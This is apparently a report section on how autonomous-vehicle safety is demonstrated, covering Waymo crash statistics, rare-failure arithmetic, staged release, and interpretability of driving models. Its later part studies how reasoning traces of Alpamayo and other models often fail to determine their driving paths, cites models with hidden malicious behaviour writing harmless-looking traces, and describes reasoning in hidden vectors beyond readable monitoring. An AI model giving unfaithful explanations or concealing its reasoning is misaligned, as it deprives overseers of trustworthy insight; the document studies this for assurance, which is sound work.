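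Most simulated driving is uneventful, so testers run extra hard cases and then correct for how often those cases really occur, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out very close to the car in one encounter in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 100 such cases and never otherwise. Random simulation would produce about one collision in 100,000 runs, so 50 collisions would take about 5 million runs. If testers make half of the runs hard cases, they get about 50 collisions in only 10,000 runs. Hard cases are now 500 times too common, so the testers count each collision as 1/500. That gives 0.1 collisions in 10,000 runs, or the correct rate of one in 100,000.

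The correction works only if the testers know how often pedestrians really step out that close, and only if simulated pedestrians, cameras and brakes behave like real ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible where testers can automate the tests or have a simulation they can trust, but that road vehicles are harder to test because they constantly interact with varied surroundings. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, found recurring faults in safety cases for autonomous vehicles, whose arguments commonly rest on simulation, field testing or past use.

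Waymo has used simulation to estimate how its software would affect road deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the crashes people have, but it doesn't cover crashes that only an automated car would cause, because the historical data contain none.

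### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any operator. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
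|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. There were 88 of them, compared with 169 expected.

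To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where the cars operate. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They give most weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. Human injury rates differ greatly by location, with 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

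Robotaxi crash rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An operator knows only its own mileage, so it can calculate only the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing that with the rate of crashes among human drivers would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

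The human records are also incomplete. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas operators of autonomous vehicles must report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many of those crashes go unreported.

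Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals with an exact method for counts of rare, independent events. Its published figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. For a count of 3, the method gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8, so even the top of the range is 85 per cent below the benchmark. For injury crashes, the count is about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain either difference. But the intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which could arise if drivers in a city report fewer crashes than the national estimate allows for.

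Several other differences could affect the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the traffic data are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test for Waymo, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

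Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in the crash reports that all US operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of reasonably severe crashes of driverless cars, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag evidence is strong, since it shows about the same reduction as the injury figures.

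Waymo's own employees do this research. The methods have passed peer review, for example in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The company also publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations, but it chose the outcomes, exclusions and corrections.

### Independent analyses

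Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. They read the description of each crash in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

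The IIHS results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) vary more by city than Waymo's. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few miles. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because Waymo's covers injuries and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should therefore say which outcome it refers to. For injury crashes in all four cities, the IIHS reduction is 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

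Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

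The same study found weaknesses in the federal data. Operators write the crash descriptions themselves, and Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the operators' descriptions. Operators also tow a car when it can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight, so a count of towed vehicles exaggerates how serious some types of crash are.

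Safety records are of limited use for judging the whole industry because operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS researchers found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, a former competitor, and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates for either company. Without rates, it is hard to judge safety, since a growing fleet can have more crashes even as it becomes safer. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell. IIHS President David Harkey concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

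A crash record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody, such as Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The calculation behind this is short. If a fatal crash has probability p in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). The largest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

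e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate for human drivers at a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show that a car is at least this safe, an operator needs about 300 million miles without a death. The total rises to about 474 million miles after one death and about 630 million after two. Crashes caused by another driver count too, since the human rate also includes them.

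Driving 300 million miles used to seem hopeless for a single company. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that it would take Waymo about 23 years at the pace it was then driving, which was 50,000 paid rides a week at an assumed 5 miles or so each. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four oldest markets, or 3.5 million a week. At that rate, 300 million miles would take less than two years.

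But matching human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is widely accepted that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold improvement would be a disaster, because driverless cars would still cause 320 deaths a year in Germany. A car 100 times safer would have one fatal crash in 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 billion miles without a death, or more than 160 years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace.

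Aircraft have similar targets. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type, which can total up to a billion flights. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By their rule for testing, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running for another n hours without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take about 115,000 years with one machine or more than a century with 1,000. Having 95 per cent confidence in the failure rate requires three times as much testing.

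### Why prior confidence matters so much

Aircraft manufacturers get most of their confidence from the classical methods, not from testing for 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to combine that confidence with testing, using a technique called conservative Bayesian inference.

Suppose engineers have designed and verified a system so carefully that they are 95 per cent sure it contains no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. Nobody knows how often a dangerous fault, if there is one, would cause a failure, so the calculation uses whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. Even then, the probability that the system will run for another 10n hours without failing is at least 96 per cent. If nothing is known about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing, the rule that gives it an even chance of running another n hours without failing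 gives it only about a 9 per cent chance of running another 10n.

This makes staged release possible, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system might operate for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because there are few copies. Testing for 10,000 hours, which ten machines can do in six weeks, is enough to support that first year. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and so on up to a billion. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to airliners. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, and flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. But those 1,000 flights only have to support the first six months with a small fleet.

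Testing raises the engineers' initial confidence of 95 per cent by only about one percentage point, to 96 per cent, so the result depends mostly on that starting figure. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have that much confidence in learned systems, because these are too opaque, and write that such systems "may therefore be ineligible". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that autonomous vehicle software cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

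Zhao and colleagues offer a way around this. An assessor doesn't have to believe that the car is faultless, only that its failure rate is probably below some small value ε. Suppose the assessor gives this a probability θ and wants to show that the rate is below p, which is larger than ε. The method considers every prior distribution that fits this belief and picks the least favourable one. For a record with no failures, that one puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can be confident that the rate is below p to the degree

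C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundred times lower. The number of fatality-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence is then:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

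An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident needs about as many miles as the simple 3/n rule requires, although the assessor's confidence and the rule's don't mean quite the same thing. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs a quarter as many miles, and a sceptic needs far more.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulation results, the history of similar systems, and guards, such as a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. If engineers can verify that subsystem conventionally, it may deserve a high θ even though the network doesn't. This seems the best available answer to Bloomfield and Rushby, but it depends on engineers being able to verify the guard. If the guard relies on a trained network to detect pedestrians, 90 per cent confidence that the whole car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is much harder to justify.

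The formula also assumes that each mile is an independent test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that if an assessor doubts this, a run of consecutive failures requires more testing afterwards than the same number of separate failures.

### Software updates, new cities and bad weather

All these calculations treat the machine and its surroundings as fixed, but operators change both all the time. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company defends pooling them because researchers commonly do this with safety technologies, recent miles make up most of the total, and splitting the data would leave too little in each part for firm conclusions.

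These are good reasons to think the service has reduced injuries so far, but they don't show that the next version is safe. If an operator with Waymo's 2026 mileage released new software every month, each version would drive about 15 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only rule out fatal crash rates above one per 5 million miles, which is 20 times the human rate. Retraining can also change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update, because the same weights are used in all of them. Waymo assesses the safety of new releases separately. It tests each candidate version against its own acceptance criteria, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

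The old record should still count as some evidence if a new version differs little from the last, or if a guard prevents most accidents whichever version is driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much earlier evidence adds in a related case, where a car's software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. Dangerous scenarios make up 14 per cent of driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, the assessor can be 84 per cent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 90 per cent. About 120 more summer scenarios would produce the same increase, so a winter scenario adds, on average, roughly an eighth as much evidence as a summer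 one. The benefit of each additional winter scenario also shrinks as more are collected.

The example is favourable because the car moves to easier conditions. An assessor could not justify the same assumption for a car moving from Phoenix to a city with snow. The paper leaves software updates to future work. For an update, 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse would be harder to justify, because weather statistics can show that summer is easier than winter, but there is no comparably simple way to compare two sets of neural-network weights.

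A small change in driving conditions can greatly increase a car's failure rate. Suppose a car fails in one in a million scenarios on dry roads and one in 10,000 on snow. A perfect record in a desert city would be no evidence of how the car performs on snow. If the car then moves to a city where 10 per cent of driving is on snow, its overall failure rate rises 11-fold, to about 11 per million (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴). Waymo says that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, where it has driven relatively little, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for them.

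The National Academies regard this as a weakness of machine learning in general, because its algorithms and theory have traditionally assumed that conditions stay the same. They propose dividing test data into scenarios and estimating how much harm could result in each, so that developers can calculate the risk for many mixtures of conditions, not just the one they recorded.

So far, Waymo's results have held up in new places. In its June 2026 safety update, the company reported that it had added airport service and reached statistically significant results in Atlanta, a city with different road layouts and traffic. Over more than 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This is evidence that the software can cope with an unfamiliar warm city.

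### Regression tests, early signs and gradual expansion

To catch a bad update before it kills anyone, operators start with regression testing, which means running the new version through all the scenarios that earlier versions passed. This catches known faults that have returned, but it can't show that the update has introduced no new ones, because a retrained network may fail in a scenario that wasn't tested.

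They also watch for leading indicators, events that are much more common than deaths and should become more frequent if safety gets worse, such as hard braking, near misses and minor crashes. In 41 per cent of the Waymo collisions reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mile per hour.

An indicator is useful only if it has a stable relationship with the harm it stands for, and a new kind of driver may change that relationship. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one crash with serious injuries for every 12 to 18 injury crashes, depending on whether the correction for unreported crashes is included. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included 10 to 15 serious ones, but there were about 3. Here, counting injury crashes made the cars look more dangerous than they were. It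 could make a system with a different weakness, such as failing to see pedestrians at high speed, look safer than it is.

Zhao and colleagues warn against judging safety by how often a human safety driver has to take over from the software, which is a popular indicator. They say that extrapolating a falling trend in takeovers can help a company plan its testing but doesn't support a safety claim.

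The records also have to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car's plan go ahead. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad prove that assessors who make cautious assumptions to allow for this can still be dangerously overconfident. Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking to find out whether it was necessary.

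Gradual expansion limits the damage if the tests and indicators miss a problem. Suppose an operator first releases an update to a few cars that drive a million miles in total. If the new version is ten times as deadly as a human driver, the expected number of deaths in that trial is 0.1, compared with 1.5 if the whole fleet used it for a month. A million miles is far too few to measure the death rate, but it can reveal a large change in the rate of injury crashes. At Waymo's present rate, four or more injury crashes would occur in only about one in 200 such trials. If the update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, that many would occur in about half of the trials, so the operator would need several million miles to be reasonably sure of detecting the decline in safety.

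Waymo has expanded in steps. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and started a limited service in Austin in 2024. This resembles the staged release that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, but lacks the initial proof of quality that their calculation requires. It also relies on the operator to slow the expansion when the evidence is weak. Koopman worried that Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, might press it to expand too fast, and pointed to Cruise as a warning.

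## Making the machine's reasoning readable

When crashes become more frequent after an update, the operator knows something is wrong but not what. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on a clear road. Its perception system may have detected a pedestrian who wasn't there. It may have detected a real person on the pavement and wrongly predicted that they would step out. Or the planner may have had correct information and chosen the wrong action. These faults look the same from outside but need different repairs. To tell them apart, engineers need to see what the system perceived, what it predicted and what it intended to do.

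EASA lists other people who need such explanations, including the authorities that approve a system, the pilots and air traffic controllers who work with it, and the investigators who study it after an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby list explanations as one way to reduce the trust a guard must place in learned perception.

Engineers can divide a system into parts that exchange readable information, add explanations to a finished network, or train a network to write down its reasons before it acts. In each case the explanation must be faithful, meaning it describes what actually determined the output. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could lead an engineer to repair the wrong part.

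### Modules with readable connections

In a modular design, perception, prediction and planning are separate components that pass explicit data to each other. Perception produces a world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. One entry might be a pedestrian 18 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. An engineer can calculate by hand that the pedestrian will reach the path in about 1.4 seconds and that a car travelling at 10 metres per second will get there after 1.8 seconds, so the car has to slow down. If it didn't, the engineer can look for the entry in the log. The fault lies in prediction or planning if the entry is there, and in perception if it is missing.

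Zheng and colleagues propose the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which puts this kind of world model at the centre of machines that use large general-purpose networks. The networks interpret sensor data and suggest plans, but they don't control the vehicle directly. They fill in the symbolic world model, which lists objects, their properties and the relations between them in a form that ordinary software can query. Testers, verification tools and guards all work from this model. For example, testers can measure which combinations of road users and manoeuvres they have covered, which is more informative than counting active neurons.

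The contracts between components specify how accurately perception measures distance, as well as units, coordinate systems, how long the information stays valid, how certain it is and what a component should output when it can't determine an answer. Zheng and colleagues say that a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also supply the evidence for that label, the place and time to which it applies, and the conditions in which it is reliable. If mud covers the camera, the component should report a degraded status instead of presenting a guess as fact.

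The stack also uses language models to draft specifications and tests, which conventional tools then check. The existing system TARGET translates written traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and generates simulated scenarios from it. SAFE does much the same with accident reports. If a test fails, engineers can trace it to the rule or accident it came from.

The stack is a research agenda. Its main weakness, which its designers acknowledge, is that information may be lost when software turns sensor data into symbols and again when it turns a symbolic decision into physical control. Errors in perception also carry over into the world model.

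This loss of information is a major reason many developers prefer an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. Suppose a cyclist glances over a shoulder, as people often do before pulling out. If the world model has fields only for position, speed and type of road user, the planner never receives any information about the glance. Engineers could add a field for glances, but they can't foresee every clue that might matter.

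End-to-end training also changes what the perception layers learn. Engineers usually train a separate perception module to match labelled objects, so training may penalise an error in locating a parked car 80 metres away as heavily as an error in locating a child at the kerb. In an end-to-end model, the training algorithm works backwards from errors in the planned path and adjusts every layer, including those that process the images. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker and driving-software developer NVIDIA, presents this joint training as a main advantage over hand-made interfaces and reports that industry increasingly favours it. The paper also acknowledges that end-to-end models are still fragile in rare and dangerous situations.

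The argument about lost information is plausible, but the *Alpamayo-R1* experiments compare end-to-end designs only with each other, so they don't measure how much performance a system loses by using an explicit interface. Modular designs are also limited, because an engineer can see that the pedestrian is missing from the world model but not why the perception network missed them.

Developers can also add readable outputs to an end-to-end model. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, which outputs decisions such as "yield" or "lane change" as well as a path. Its weights came out in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. These outputs don't restrict the information available for planning, but they may not reflect what determined the path unless the planner has to use them.

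### Heatmaps and probes

Other explanations start from a network that engineers have already trained. For images, the most familiar is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. If s is the network's score for "pedestrian" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, a simple heatmap shows

|∂s/∂xᵢ|

which is how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel. Applied to the animal classifier whose outputs depended on snow in the background, a good heatmap would light up the snow.

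EASA's guidance names saliency maps as one possible method, along with pictures of the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. It calls these examples illustrative because the research is still developing.

Heatmaps can look convincing without depending much on the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights no longer recognises anything, so a faithful heatmap should change drastically. Some kinds of heatmap did, including simple ones based on the formula above, but others, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. These mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph, which people easily mistake for evidence that the network has recognised the objects.

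A heatmap that passes this test still shows only which parts of the image the network is sensitive to. If the bright area covers a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, the network may be responding to the person or to the stripes.

Engineers use probes to check whether a network contains specific information. For example, they record the activations h of one layer (the numbers it passes to the next) in thousands of scenes, and label each scene by whether a pedestrian is crossing. They look for weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive when someone is crossing and negative otherwise. If the same w and b work on new scenes, the layer contains the information.

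The planner may still ignore it. To find out, engineers can remove the information from the layer,

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

and run the rest of the network on h′. If the car no longer brakes for pedestrians, and removing some unrelated direction has no such effect, the information was probably influencing the braking.

Bear Häon and colleagues made similar changes inside two models that control robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), they found directions associated with ideas such as speed and strengthened them while the models ran. This changed the robots' behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot arm, without retraining. The result is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows cause and effect, but it covers only a few features. An assurer who wants to rule out unintended behaviour needs to know about all the features that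 could matter.

### Models that write their reasons before acting

A vision-language-action model turns images and text into actions. Some write a reasoning trace, a text about the situation, before acting. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models do this for driving, and NVIDIA has published an unusually detailed account of how it built one of them, Alpamayo-R1.

The model receives images from two front-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction. A language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a trace of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), such as a sentence about slowing down for a speed bump. A smaller network, the action expert, then plans the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature for a tenth of a second. It starts with random values a and improves them in five steps:

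a ← a + 0.2·v(a, o, r)

Here, o is what the car has observed, r is the trace and v is the correction that the action expert calculates. A standard model of vehicle motion converts the result into a path.

In training, the model first learns to predict the paths of recorded drives, then learns to write traces, and finally improves at both by trial and error.

For the second stage, NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments with traces, some written by people and others by large general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The human labellers first watched two seconds of video and noted what might affect the driving. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list and explained it using only what they had noted. This stopped them from explaining a decision by something that hadn't happened yet. However, the traces are onlookers' explanations of what a driver did,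 so a model that imitates them learns to write what an onlooker would find plausible.

In the final stage, the model produces several traces and paths for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Another AI model grades each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. A set of rules checks whether the decision in the trace matches the path. Further terms reward paths that resemble human driving and penalise collisions and jerky motion. *Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened as the researchers added these rewards to a small version of the model:

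| Training | Grade for reasoning | Share of traces matching the path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the traces much better but less likely to match what the car would do. An assurer who read only the traces would have thought the model had become easier to understand. With all the rewards, about one trace in six still failed the matching test, though some failed because the rules couldn't parse the text.

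Writing traces also seems to improve driving, though the improvement is clearer in path prediction than in safety. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the path the human driver took, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained without traces. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 per cent (±3 percentage points) to 11 per cent (±2). Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, well within the margin of error. The distance between incidents that were the car's own fault hardly changed, at 0.87 kilometres compared with 0.86.

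### Whether the action follows the text

Better driving doesn't prove that the reasoning traces are faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. Training a network to write traces might improve its internal representation of the road even if the planner ignores the text.

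Alpamayo's design makes this possible. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to both the trace and everything the language model has stored about the images, so it can plan from the images alone. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the planner can get information about the scene only through the written reasoning. If someone changed the decision in the text from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right. But 40 tokens can't record the exact position of every vehicle, so such a planner would lose information, as a planner in a modular design can.

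The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They kept the images the same and deleted the trace, replaced it with meaningless filler, or had another language model rewrite its decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The average changes for three of the models, on the same set of real driving scenes, were:

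| Model | Trace deleted | Filler text | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA, from another group of researchers, responded more to the removal of its text than to a change in the decision the text gave. In the fourth model, ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Changing the meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but only 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text changed the model's path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the model could plan almost the same path without written reasons.

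Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and nudging left instead of right changes a car's position by only a metre or so. But some of the rewrites changed whether the car should stop. If Alpamayo-1.5 had consistently followed those, the end of its path should have moved by tens of metres in those scenes. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, but stops after 20 metres if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The average movement over all scenes was 2.1 metres, so the text has some influence, but much less than a reader would assume.

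Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited traces with the paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the car would move left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The test used the side on which the path ended, so a trace that correctly described a nudge to the right within the lane would count as a contradiction if the road bent left. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested also lacked the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which NVIDIA rewards traces that match the path. However, Alpamayo-1.5 did have reinforcement learning and scored no better.

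AutoVLA's path agreed with its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from another data set, even though rewriting its decision had little effect on the path. This is probably because the text and the path depend on the same images. If the road turns left, the model writes "left" and plans a left turn, but the word doesn't have to cause the turn. A reviewer who checks only whether traces match paths could mistake this agreement for faithfulness.

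In another experiment, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had given as the reason for its path, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning traces never mentioned the missing object, so they depended on what the cameras showed. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between Alpamayo's reasoning traces and its paths. An annotator compared the traces from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths' sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the traces improved, but the paths often improved even when the traces stayed the same or got worse.

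*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand the causes of their driving. Ten driving models and three general ones answered questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better didn't plan more accurate paths. With so few models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship, but the result gives no reason to treat good answers as evidence of good driving.

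Training can strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check each step from the scene to its description, the justification, the decision and the path, then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. The driving model scored 4 per cent higher on their measure of faithfulness than one trained with the best existing method of aligning reasoning with actions, and 18 per cent higher than one trained on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited scenes of rare events. The researchers point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because the model could still calculate its path without using the text.

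A guard could run a similar check during a journey and trigger a fallback if the trace and the path disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the trace usually refers to things in the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the path is a list of coordinates. To compare them, the guard needs its own perception to locate the cyclist. The paper also cites research in which models with a hidden malicious behaviour still wrote harmless-looking traces.

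### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Generating readable reasoning slows a model's response. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to plan a path, including 70 milliseconds to generate 40 tokens of reasoning. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. At the same rate, a 400-token trace would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel more than 10 metres. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls verbose language reasoning too slow for real-time driving.

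Some researchers therefore have models reason without words. At each step, an ordinary language model calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden vector, turns it into one token, and uses that token to begin the next step. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues skipped the token and fed the vector straight back into the model. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000, so a model that passes vectors may need far fewer steps.

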